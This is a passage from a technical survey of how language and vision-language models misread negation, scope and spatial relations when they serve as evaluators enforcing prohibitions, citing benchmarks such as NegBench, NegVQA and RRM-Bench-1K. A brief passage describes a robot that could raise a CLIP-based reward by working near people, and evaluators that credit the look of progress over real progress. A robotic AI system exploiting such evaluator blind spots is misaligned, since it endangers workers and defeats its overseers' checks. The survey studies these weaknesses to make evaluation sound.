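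"Must not" and "need not" differ in what they negate. "The agent must not keep a log" forbids logging, so any log is a violation. "The agent need not keep a log" only removes an obligation, so nothing the agent does can violate it. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* has a similar contrast between demanding that no one marry a certain person and not demanding that anyone do so. The two are easy to confuse when translating from German, because "muss nicht" looks like "must not" but means "need not".

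### Rejecting a prohibition

Rejecting the statement "they should not do X" means only that X is permissible, so it would be a mistake to record an evaluator's rejection as support for doing X. "They should do X" and "they should not do X" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are when X is optional. The contradictory of "they should not do X" is "it is not the case that they should not do X", because exactly one of those two statements must be true.

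*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "She didn't promise to help him" to explain its labels. The sentence contradicts "She promised to help him", but it leaves open whether she promised *not* to help him, since she may have said nothing. Everyday English blurs this distinction. "I don't think you should delete that" is usually a request not to delete it, although it literally means only that the speaker doesn't hold that opinion.

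"Permitted" and "prohibited" can come apart in a similar way when a rule does not address a case. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The rule clearly doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't expressly permit it either, so a careful reader may answer "no" to both questions. Dong and colleagues therefore ask both and combine the answers:

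x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

Here q is 1 if the reader says the rule permits the case, q′ is 1 if the reader says the rule prohibits it, and each is otherwise 0. Answering "no" to both questions gives x = 0.5, halfway between allowed and forbidden. An evaluator that checked only whether the rule permits the case, and treated "no" as a violation, would report the student.

### How well models handle scope

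*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can tell when a negation affects an inference. The model must decide whether one sentence guarantees another. "The cowboy fell off a horse" does not guarantee that he fell off a racehorse. With "did not" in both sentences, the first does guarantee the second, because someone who did not fall off any horse did not fall off a racehorse. Other versions contain an irrelevant negation ("The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse") or two that cancel out ("There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse"). The dataset has 1,202 sets of six versions.

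With the best prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 82% right overall. It scored between 89% and 99% on the four versions in which the negations were absent, irrelevant or cancelled out. But it scored 69% when a single negation mattered and 43%, worse than guessing (50%), when an irrelevant negation was added. A program that ignored every negation would get four of the six versions right, so the overall score makes the model seem much better at handling negation than it is.

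The same model did well on a more natural task. When it had to finish short stories whose sensible ending depended on the scope of a negation, 92% to 95% of its endings fitted. She et al. conclude that it could reason about negation but struggled with the unusual format of the first task. They also trained a smaller model, DeBERTa. After training that included sentences with a single relevant negation, it scored 100% on both versions of the test where one negation mattered, but 8.9% where two cancelled out. It had apparently learned to reverse its answer whenever a sentence contained a relevant negation. After training on ScoNe's own examples, it scored 100% on every version. The results include no human baseline.

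Truong and colleagues looked at negations that apply to less than a whole clause. For example, "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" contains a "not", but she did feel betrayed. Their test, NaN-NLI, has 258 sentence pairs built from 48 such sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 0.629 out of 1 and got every pair right for only 14 of the 48 sentences. It made no errors on contrasts like "not on Friday but on Saturday", but got 56% of the pairs wrong when they combined "not" with a quantity, as in "not one mistake" or "not ten minutes ago". That is a concern for rules that set limits, such as "not more than three emails". The two annotators agreed closely on the labels, but Truong and colleagues did not measure how accurately other people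 answer.

CondaQA tested both people and models on scope edits, which change what a negation applies to. For example, one passage describes a ban on selling alcohol and on carrying it outside the home, and the edited version bans only the sales. Scope edits changed the answers to 70.6% of the questions. People answered both versions correctly 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the best model. When that model had answered the original question correctly, it was right about the edited passage 91% of the time if the answer stayed the same, but only 63% of the time if the answer changed. An evaluator with this weakness would tend to apply the old version of a rule after someone had narrowed it.

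All the results above come from models from 2022 or earlier. *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 153 ambiguous sentences that each have one reading most people prefer. For example, "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table" almost certainly describes a single table. GPT-4 chose the preferred reading 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people. It still chose correctly 75% of the time when it saw only the answer options, so common sense explains part of its score. On a larger set of 837 sentences, 22% of which combined a negation with a quantity, GPT-4 scored 96%, though it had helped to write that set.

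There is little evidence on how models from 2025 and 2026 resolve the scope of a negation, so it is unclear how far the older models' errors persist.

### Choosing a reading without mentioning it

GPT-4 did much worse when Kamath and colleagues asked it directly what ambiguous sentences could mean. They gave it claims that a sentence may, cannot or can only have a certain meaning, and it correctly labelled 64% of them as true or false, where guessing would give 50%. The questions are awkward, which may account for some of the errors. Still, a model that usually finds the reading most people prefer but often fails to recognise the others is likely to pick one without saying that the wording is ambiguous.

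Models may also tend towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence. *Understanding Quantifier Scope with Large Language Models*, by Fang, Li and Cong, found that most of the models it tested in English and Chinese favoured surface readings. English speakers generally do too, according to *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025). These studies used sentences such as "A child climbed every tree", so the tendency may not extend to negation. If it does, an evaluator would take "all doors must not be open" to mean that every door must be shut, whatever the author intended.

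To tell whether an evaluator misread an ambiguous rule or chose one reading without saying so, a developer can rewrite the rule in two clear versions and test the evaluator on each. If it judges both correctly, it can handle the scope, and the original wording is the problem. Running the evaluator several times on the original rule is a weaker test, because it may choose the same reading every time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for this kind of reduction to a single answer, for instance when someone asks a model what a legal term means.

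Asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule is does not work well either. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies, with 30 people for each policy, and measured how much they disagreed. A language model's direct ratings of the policies' ambiguity were only weakly related to this disagreement. Having a model play 30 different people and judge concrete cases worked better, but the correlation with the human results was still a moderate 0.48, and it comes from a single subject area. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also looks for disagreement, among a panel of LLM judges, and warns that even precise rules become ambiguous when someone applies them to new situations.

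Newer models have similar trouble with other kinds of ambiguity. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) reports that openly available models tested on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences were overconfident and missed alternative meanings. When told to look for other meanings, they produced far-fetched ones. Larger models and those built for reasoning did better.

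A model that recognises an ambiguity may still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often tell that a question was ambiguous when asked, but they rarely requested clarification on their own. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to do so, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a request for clarification as a correct response to an underspecified question, so researchers can score this behaviour.

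Both of these tests are for assistants, which can ask the user what a rule means. An evaluator usually has to return a label, often with nobody to ask, and there may be no published test of whether evaluators ask about ambiguous rules. Developers could at least let them answer "rule unclear". This should be separate from "cannot tell", so that developers know whether to rewrite the rule or, if the view was blocked, add another camera.

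## Can models that read images tell presence from absence?

A rule such as "no people in the zone" requires an evaluator to confirm that something is missing from a picture. Dual-encoder models such as CLIP are very bad at this. When the only correct caption says what a picture does not show, CLIP picks it from four options 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Generative vision-language models do much better, but they are still less accurate when a question contains a negation.

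### Why captions teach CLIP so little about "no"

CLIP learned from pictures on the internet and their captions. At each training step, it turns a batch of N pictures and their N captions into vectors. The training then makes each picture's vector more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other N − 1. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, training reduces this quantity for each picture, apart from a scaling constant:

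−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

This method, called contrastive training, rewards the model only for telling the right caption from the others in the batch, and nouns are usually enough for that. If the other captions describe weddings, trucks and soup, the words "dog" and "grass" identify the picture of a dog on the grass. The word "not" would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "a dog not on the grass". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that such pairs of captions rarely appear in the same batch, even a very large one. Negated captions are also scarce, because people write about what a picture shows.

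Having only one vector for each caption makes negation harder to represent, because a good vector for "no dog" would have to be close to pictures of kitchens, beaches and traffic, which have little in common except the absence of a dog.

### How NegBench works

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, the most detailed test of this weakness. It has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, drawn from COCO and VOC2007 (everyday photographs with labelled objects), MSR-VTT (short videos), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and computer-generated pictures. Most tasks have one version with captions from fixed templates and another in which Meta's LLaMA 3.1 reworded them.

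For each picture, the researchers listed some things it shows and some that are absent but would fit the scene. For a picture of a dining table, a missing fork is a harder test than a missing giraffe.

In the retrieval task, the model ranks pictures by their similarity to a caption. The researchers added a statement to each picture's ordinary caption that some object is absent. One caption, for example, describes people making pies near a wall of pots and pans and includes the statement that there is no fork. The score, recall@5, is the share of captions for which the right picture is among the top five. On COCO, CLIP's recall fell from 54.8% with the original captions to 48.0% with the negated ones. Two versions of CLIP trained on other data lost 7.6 and 7.7 points.

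The drops were larger on the generated pictures, which come in pairs that differ by a single object. NegCLIP, a version trained to be more sensitive to how words combine, lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

Retrieval scores are hard to interpret because only one picture counts as correct for each caption. Many pictures in COCO fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", and a model that finds one of the others gets no credit. Sammani and colleagues therefore had a generative model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge the top result for each caption. CLIP's top picture matched the rest of the caption for 47.2% of all captions, and for 40.3% of all captions it also lacked the excluded object. So about 15% of the otherwise suitable pictures contained the excluded object. That is a much milder failure than the multiple-choice results suggest, though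 many suitable pictures would lack the object even if CLIP ignored the "no". The researchers inferred the judge's reliability from its scores on harder visual tests.

In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the caption most similar to the image from four options. The correct caption may be an affirmation ("This image includes A"), a negation ("This image does not include B") or a hybrid ("This image includes A but not B"). The wrong options are hard negatives, which mention the same objects but get their presence or absence wrong. For example, one picture shows a motorbike and no person, and the correct caption says there is no person. The wrong captions say there is a person but no motorbike, that there is a person, and that there is no motorbike ("This image does not feature a motorbike").

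### Does CLIP really score below chance?

The first version of the NegBench paper, from January 2025, reported that CLIP answered 15% of the questions correctly on COCO and 8% on VOC2007, where guessing would get 25%. The later conference version gives 39% for COCO and does not explain the change. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, tested CLIP again and got 39.3% on COCO and 38.7% on VOC2007, so the higher figures are probably right. CLIP's overall score is therefore above chance, but many other dual encoders score close to 25%.

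However, the overall score combines very different results. The table shows Pokhrel and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's original CLIP and for a version trained on LAION-2B, a public collection.

| Model and pictures | Correct answer is affirmative | Correct answer is hybrid | Correct answer is only a negation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, COCO | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% | 39.3% |
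| OpenAI CLIP, VOC2007 | 82.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, COCO | 44.5% | 14.9% | 14.0% | 24.8% |
| LAION-2B CLIP, VOC2007 | 66.3% | 37.0% | 5.4% | 27.6% |

The motorbike question shows how a model can do so much worse than guessing. A model that matches nouns and ignores "no" and "not" would give the correct caption a low similarity score, because that caption mentions only a person, who isn't in the picture. It would pick "This image does not feature a motorbike" because the motorbike is in the picture. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a model that is right only 3% of the time has to be recognising the motorbike and then choosing the caption that denies it.

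This is affirmation bias. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most CLIP-type models choose negated captions too often. They choose "does not feature a motorbike" because they treat it much like "motorbike". The name can be misleading because it sounds like a preference for affirmative captions.

The test's design affects the scores. In 67% of the questions, no affirmative option is correct, and Alhamoud and colleagues think this leads biased models to choose an option that wrongly denies an object is present. Depending on the mix of questions, the same CLIP model could score anywhere from 3% to 83% on VOC2007, so its overall score is not very informative. The wrong options also affect the scores. If the only choices were "a motorbike" and "no motorbike", a model that ignored "no" would score about 50%.

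But the design doesn't explain away the bias, because the trap catches only a model that neglects the negation. Pokhrel and colleagues also gave CLIP close-up crops of each picture, weighted towards the objects that the captions mentioned, which should help a model that understands the captions. On COCO, the crops raised accuracy on affirmative answers from 68.0% to 73.4% but lowered it on negative answers from 6.8% to 3.0%. Better matching of objects made CLIP's errors more consistent, which is hard to explain unless it neglects the negation.

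The hybrid scores are less informative because the absent objects fit the scene. Mentioning a fork could raise a caption's similarity to a picture of a dining table even if the caption says "no fork".

### Larger, newer and medical models

Larger dual encoders are not clearly better at handling negation. Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found no meaningful gain from size. Two more recent designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, did not beat the original CLIP either. Better general matching of images to captions evidently doesn't bring an understanding of negation. The large version of SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, is much better than the original CLIP at finding pictures from ordinary captions, with a recall@5 of 76.9% against 54.8%, but it scored 25.1% on COCO and 24.5% on VOC2007 in Pokhrel and colleagues' tests.

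NegBench also tests two models trained on medical images and text. In a control task, the models had to identify whether an X-ray showed lung opacity (a cloudy area) or another condition, atelectasis. In the negation task, the options were "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. Negation may not account for the whole drop, because the control task compares two conditions and the negation task asks about only one. But a model that confuses these two statements can't reliably check a report that a patient does not have a condition.

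### What happens to "no" inside the model

To see how the models represent negation, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative captions (such as "This image includes A") and 24 negated captions (such as "This image lacks A") for each of several objects. They turned the captions into vectors and plotted them in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.

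In the plots for CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated captions for an object overlap. "A dog" and "no dog" are in nearly the same place, so their similarity to any picture is nearly the same. The researchers also plotted vectors from a Sentence Transformer, a model trained only on text. Its captions separate by object in one direction and by negation in another, as they should. It also places "flowers but not cats" on the line between "flowers" and "not cats".

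ConCLIP has a different problem. It separates affirmative captions from negated ones, but all the negated captions collapse towards a single point, whatever object they mention, so the model can represent that something is absent but not what. With ConCLIP, "no people in the zone" and "no forklifts in the zone" would get almost the same score for any frame. Sammani and colleagues found that ConCLIP returned completely unrelated pictures for some negated captions. The problem was worst on short queries. On 900 simple ones, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, its top result was right 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for ordinary CLIP. On NegBench's longer captions the two were about equal.

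A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of a vector, so overlap in the plot does not prove that CLIP has lost the negation. To test whether CLIP keeps it, Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording. They trained a linear classifier to tell the original captions from the negated ones, using the values inside CLIP's text network. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three versions of CLIP they tried.

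So CLIP's text network encodes the presence of a negation in a caption, but the negation has little effect on the similarity score. The classifier could succeed just by detecting words like "no" and "without", which is much easier than working out what they exclude. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in language models, where the negation signal was nearly the same whatever the question was about.

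### Seven languages

In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) translated NegBench's 5,914 COCO questions into six other languages, chosen to vary in how they express negation. Greek, for instance, uses a phrase meaning "there does not exist", while Arabic can attach the negation to another word. The table gives the share of questions that three dual encoders answered correctly.

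| Language | CLIP | SigLIP | MultiCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Spanish | 33.6% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| Chinese | 25.5% | 31.9% | 42.5% |
| Russian | 20.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Greek | 18.0% | 28.1% | 38.9% |
| Arabic | 15.7% | 28.3% | 40.6% |
| Tagalog | 11.8% | 27.2% | 41.6% |

CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so it may not recognise many words in the other languages. That alone would lower its scores to about 25%, not to 12%. It may also recognise some nouns but miss the negation, or favour certain options because of their length or format. Scores by type of answer would help distinguish between these explanations, but Moraitaki and colleagues report only totals.

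MultiCLIP, which was trained on multiple languages, is almost equally accurate in all seven languages and slightly better in Russian than in English, but its average accuracy is only 41.2%. Multilingual training seems to remove most of the gap between languages without fixing the problem with negation. Corrections may bring the gap back, since one tuned on English raised MultiCLIP's English score to 66.1% but lowered its scores in Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

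The translations came from Google Translate, and native speakers checked only 30 questions per language, about 0.5% of the total. Mistranslated negations could explain some of the smaller differences.

### Generative models

Generative models don't have to compress a whole caption into one vector before comparing it with the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues gave the multiple-choice questions to LLaVA, an early generative model, and it did much better than the CLIP models. LLaVA processes pictures with one of CLIP's image networks, so the image side can't be the main cause of CLIP's failure. LLaVA probably did better because it processes the captions with a language model, which was trained on plenty of negated text. It also had the advantage of receiving all four options together, whereas CLIP scores each one separately.

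Generative models still have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,379 two-choice questions about pictures, adapted from 20 existing datasets. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o negate each question, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They kept the original correct answer and one wrong answer, and swapped which of the two counted as correct. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o had negated 97 properly.

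The 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. They call it the best model, but Molmo-72B scored higher on the negated questions in their detailed results, at 74.5%. Several smaller models scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

A rough calculation shows how often a model took account of the negation. Let *a* be its accuracy on the original questions and *r* the share of negated questions in which it registers the "not". When it misses the "not", it gives the original answer, so it is right only if it would have got the original question wrong. If *r* does not depend on whether the model knows the answer, its accuracy on the negated questions is

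r·a + (1 − r)(1 − a)

This gives an *r* of about 77% for Qwen2-VL-72B, about 83% for Molmo-72B, and only about 36% for DeepSeek-VL-7B, which fell from 79.8% to 41.9%.

In some model families, accuracy on the negated questions fell as models got larger and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues think it fell because knowing more of the answers hurts a model that ignores the negation, and rose because larger models learned to handle "not". Their explanation for the fall also fits Jang and colleagues' results, but it does not fit the Cambrian family, one of Zhang and colleagues' main examples. From 8 to 13 billion parameters, Cambrian's accuracy barely changed on the original questions (83.8% and 83.6%) but fell from 55.7% to 50.3% on the negated ones, so the larger model must have registered the negation less often. With only a few sizes in each family, this could be an accident of how the developers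 trained each model.

The questions are as odd as "What is not the capital of Spain?", but in this case there is some evidence of how people handle them. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89% right. Nine of their 11 errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge and two from faulty questions, so none came from the negation. However, they knew what they were testing, which other people would not. The models also had to answer with a letter without reasoning first.

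### Results from 2026

Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, gave NegVQA to several recent models with a plain prompt. LLaVA-OneVision2-8B got 73.2% and Qwen3VL-8B got 70.6%, close to the scores of the 72-billion-parameter models in the original study. InternVL3-8B got 65.1%, and Qwen3VL-2B got 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

Cai and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without using "not", "no" or "without". Qwen3VL-8B did much worse on these, scoring 50.5%, and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 60.6%. Cai and colleagues do not report scores on affirmative versions of either set of questions, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with negation. But better prompts alone raised InternVL3-8B's score on NegVQA from 65.1% to 79.1%, which suggests that it often recognized what it needed in the image but misread the question.

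How much negation lowers a model's accuracy depends heavily on the form of the task. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generative models on satellite and aerial images. Negation lowered accuracy by an average of 8.6% on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows one thing without another. The average drop was 21.3% on scene classification, where the negated labels served as wrong options. On that task, accuracy fell by 63.7% for GeoChat, a model made for such images. Two models built to reason before answering did no better than the others.

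Yes-or-no questions most resemble an evaluator's work, so the smaller drop is encouraging. But accuracy also depended on what the question negated. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 80.2% of the questions about missing objects, 69.5% of those about attributes such as colour, and 60.5% of those about states or conditions. Many rules concern states, such as a rule that no door may be open.

All of these models are fairly small and have openly available weights. The nearest evidence for the strongest commercial models comes from Yoon and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their original answer on 26% to 43% of negated questions about pictures. However, that test asked for alternative answers, not whether something was absent. Generative models therefore have a weaker form of the problem than dual encoders. They often act on the negation, and many of their remaining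 errors depend on how the question is asked, whereas CLIP's similarity score hardly reflects the negation.

### Scoring frames against "no people in the zone"

Suppose a developer points a camera at a loading zone and measures the CLIP similarity between each frame and the sentence "no people in the zone". A high score is meant to show that the zone is empty. On the evidence above, the score would often rise when someone walks in, because the frame would then match the word "people". If the evaluator passes frames that score above a threshold, it would tend to pass frames with people in them and flag empty ones. If the developer used the score to train a robot, the robot could get a higher score by working where people are.

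A fixed camera probably makes this worse. When CLIP searches a large photo collection, the rest of the caption rules out most of the wrong pictures, which helps explain why negation lowered its recall on COCO by only about 7 points. But every frame from this camera shows the same zone, so the presence of people may be the main thing that changes the score. NegBench's generated pairs, which differ by one object, are the closest match, and they produced the largest drops. None of the tests used a fixed camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

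CLIP detects the objects themselves reasonably well, so its main problem with this rule is the word "no". Pokhrel and colleagues measured the similarity of pictures to plain phrases of the form "a photo of a ...". Going by an object detector's labels, a picture containing the object scored higher than one without it in about 90% of comparisons.

Even a model that reads negation correctly must still prove that something is absent. Pokhrel and colleagues stress that weak evidence of an object's presence does not prove its absence. A low score for "people" could mean that the zone is empty, or that a worker is far away or standing behind a forklift. Generative models face the same difficulty. Han and colleagues found that even Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could fail to confirm that something was missing from a satellite image, where the objects are often tiny. An evaluator that assumes undetected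 people are absent will miss violations by those who are hardest to see.

The sampling and averaging errors from the knife example also occur in video. NegBench averages the vectors of four evenly spaced frames for its video tasks, so a person who enters and leaves the zone between two of those frames doesn't affect the score.

Nearly all of these tests check only whether an object is in the picture, but enforcing most prohibitions requires more than that. If workers must stay out of the loading zone, a worker standing just outside it is in the frame but has not broken the rule. Similarly, the knife is in view whether or not the robot breaks the rule "do not touch the knife".

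## Can visual evaluators judge where things are and notice a broken constraint?

Many physical prohibitions are about where things are in relation to each other. For example, a robot may handle a knife but not put it to the left of the plate, and a forklift must stay more than two metres from workers. To enforce such rules, an evaluator has to judge direction, distance, support or contact. The best current model correctly answers about four out of five spatial questions about a single picture. Models are much worse at noticing the moment in a video when a robot puts something in the wrong place, although several can tell from the whole recording that the robot failed.

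### Whose left?

"Left" depends on a viewpoint. Let x be an object's position from left to right as the robot sees it. The knife is to the left of the plate if

x(knife) < x(plate)

A camera facing the robot swaps the robot's left and right in the image, as in the earlier knife example, while a camera behind the robot preserves them. A camera at the side of the table shows the robot's left as nearer or farther, so the evaluator has to judge depth instead. Some objects also have their own left. The left of a chair can mean the left of someone sitting in it, but a plate has no left of its own because it has no front.

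Researchers deal with this by choosing a convention. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) measures all directions from the robot's position. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) instructs its label-checking model to use the robot's base, or the camera if the base is out of sight. That fallback is practical for labelling videos, but it would be risky in a safety rule. If someone tilted a camera that faces the robot until the base was out of view, "left" would switch sides, and an act that had broken the rule would now comply with it. Writing "on the robot's left" avoids the switch, provided the evaluator can work out which way the robot faces.

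### Spatial questions about pictures

Three older benchmarks showed that vision-language models were poor at spatial relations. *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, or VSR (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022), tests whether a model can tell if a sentence about a picture is true, using 66 relations such as "under" and "facing". People got more than 95% right and the best models about 70%. ARO, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", which many CLIP-type models could not do reliably. What'sUp (Amita Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) uses photographs of the same objects in different positions, such as a dog under a table or on top of it. A model that nearly matched people on ordinary questions about pictures scored 56%, compared with 99% for people.

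Newer models do much better. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,256 four-option questions about simulated households and told the models which spatial conventions to use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the general questions.

| Model | One picture, all questions | One picture, direction | One picture, distance | Several pictures, all questions |
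|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 85.8 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Molmo2-8B (open) | 51.8 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 50.6 | 42.0 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5. Open models are much weaker, though developers often prefer them as evaluators because they are cheap to run on every frame. Scores tend to fall when the answer depends on several pictures taken as the robot turns or moves. Several open models did no better than guessing on direction questions of this kind.

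To avoid disputed answers, Chen and colleagues filtered out arrangements in which a relation only just holds, so the questions leave out the hardest cases. An evaluator checking a real rule cannot skip these cases, because a robot may well put the knife down almost directly in front of the plate.

Depth seems to be a particular weakness. In *TuringSpace*, from November 2026, models solve interactive puzzles about three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Perception errors caused 57.1% of the leading models' failures, and the main cause for every model was misjudging depth. The models also misread the results of their own actions. An evaluator that misjudges depth will have trouble with any rule about touching, because a gripper just in front of a knife and a gripper resting on it can look almost the same.

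Perception also limits the strongest models on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. That category is broader than spatial relations, so the figure does not show how often models misjudge position. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so it is harder than a random set of easy questions.

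Two of their results still matter for evaluators. A prohibition requires a correct judgment at every moment, so consistency is a better guide than accuracy on one try. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. Reasoning considerably improved some models' handling of negation in the logic test described earlier, so it may improve how an evaluator reads a rule more than how it sees the scene. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, likewise reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

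### The same arrangement in different words

A spatial rule can be worded from either object's side. "The mustard is to the right of the box" and "the box is to the left of the mustard" describe the same arrangement. Abbas and colleagues tested whether robots treat such wordings alike. They used three world-action models, which choose the robot's movements and also predict future camera images. Each model attempted 12 placements in simulation under three wordings, from the same starting positions, for 864 attempts in all.

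The robots reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often when the instruction described the position of the object they had to move than when it described the position of the other object. When moving the mustard to the right of the box, they succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts with the first wording and in 2 with the second. But the second wording worked better for placing a cube behind a bowl.

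Part of the problem may be that the models misread the sentence. Abbas and colleagues gave the language models inside these systems ten of the goals as text alone and asked what each one meant. The model in FLUX 3 Action understood all ten in the first wording but only four in the second. It reversed the relation in all six errors, for example taking "right" for "left". The model in Cosmos3 Nano got all ten right in both wordings as text, but made errors on two when it also received pictures of the scene.

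These models control robots rather than judge them, and all the instructions were affirmative. But an evaluator built on a similar language model could make the same mistake. If it read "left" as "right" in "do not put the knife to the left of the plate", it would forbid putting the knife on the right. If the knife is always on one side or the other, this has the same effect as ignoring the "not".

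The study also shows why an evaluator has to check more than the final arrangement. In one attempt, the cube ended up behind the bowl because the robot had moved the bowl. A check on the positions alone would pass this attempt, even under a rule that the bowl must not move. The robots achieved a stable placement at some point in 43.2% of attempts, but still had one at the end in only 21.8%.

Robots also move confidently toward the wrong target. When Chen and colleagues changed the requested target in a layout that their robot had trained on, the robot committed in 70.0% of 700 attempts to an object or place that the instruction had not named. For instance, when asked for the largest food item, it reached for a bag of chips instead of the oatmeal box, because the chips were the target it had learned in that layout. An evaluator that judges by smooth, purposeful movement would not catch this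 mistake.

### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark around cases like these, RRM-Bench-1K, and released it in November 2026 with their survey of robotic reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt. The failures occurred during real attempts, whereas many benchmarks create failures by editing successful recordings. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot completed a step, failed or undid something. A program turned these marks into a score over time, which falls if the robot loses progress it had made.

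Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate doing the task from looking as if one is doing it.

| Suite | What the videos show | What a good evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot makes the right movement without the right result, such as wiping a table and leaving the stain | Gives less credit than for an attempt that worked |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot handles objects well but uses the wrong one, puts it in the wrong place, omits one or breaks the required order | Gives less credit than for an attempt that met the constraint |
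| Persistence/Reversal | The robot achieves something and then loses it, such as shelving a book and knocking the shelf over | Withdraws the credit when the loss occurs |
| Visibility | The camera does not show the decisive part of the scene | Says that it cannot judge, or becomes less certain |

The Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite is the closest to a test of enforcing prohibitions. The robot's grasp, movement and release can all succeed, so an evaluator can detect the mistake only by comparing what the robot did with the instruction.

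The 27 evaluators are 19 specialised robot evaluators, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The researchers queried the general models in two ways. In the first, a model saw two frames a second apart and had to say whether the robot was closer to finishing or further away. In the second, it saw the whole video at one frame per second and gave a percentage of completion for every frame.

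### Good final scores

The best evaluators are good at comparing whole attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Final scores also work well for developers who only need to filter attempts for training data. The 10% of attempts that Robometer, a specialised evaluator, scored highest were all fully complete. So were 87% of the attempts in GPT-6.1 Sol's top 10%, compared with 47% of a random selection.

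Liang and colleagues also counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites received a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The table compares these results with each evaluator's F1 for detecting falls in the true score, second by second, in the constraint suite. F1 combines the share of real falls that an evaluator catches with the share of its reported falls that are real, and 1 is perfect. For the three general models, both columns come from queries that showed the whole video.

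| Evaluator | Failed attempts scored like completed ones | F1 for falls in the constraint suite |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.185 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.114 |
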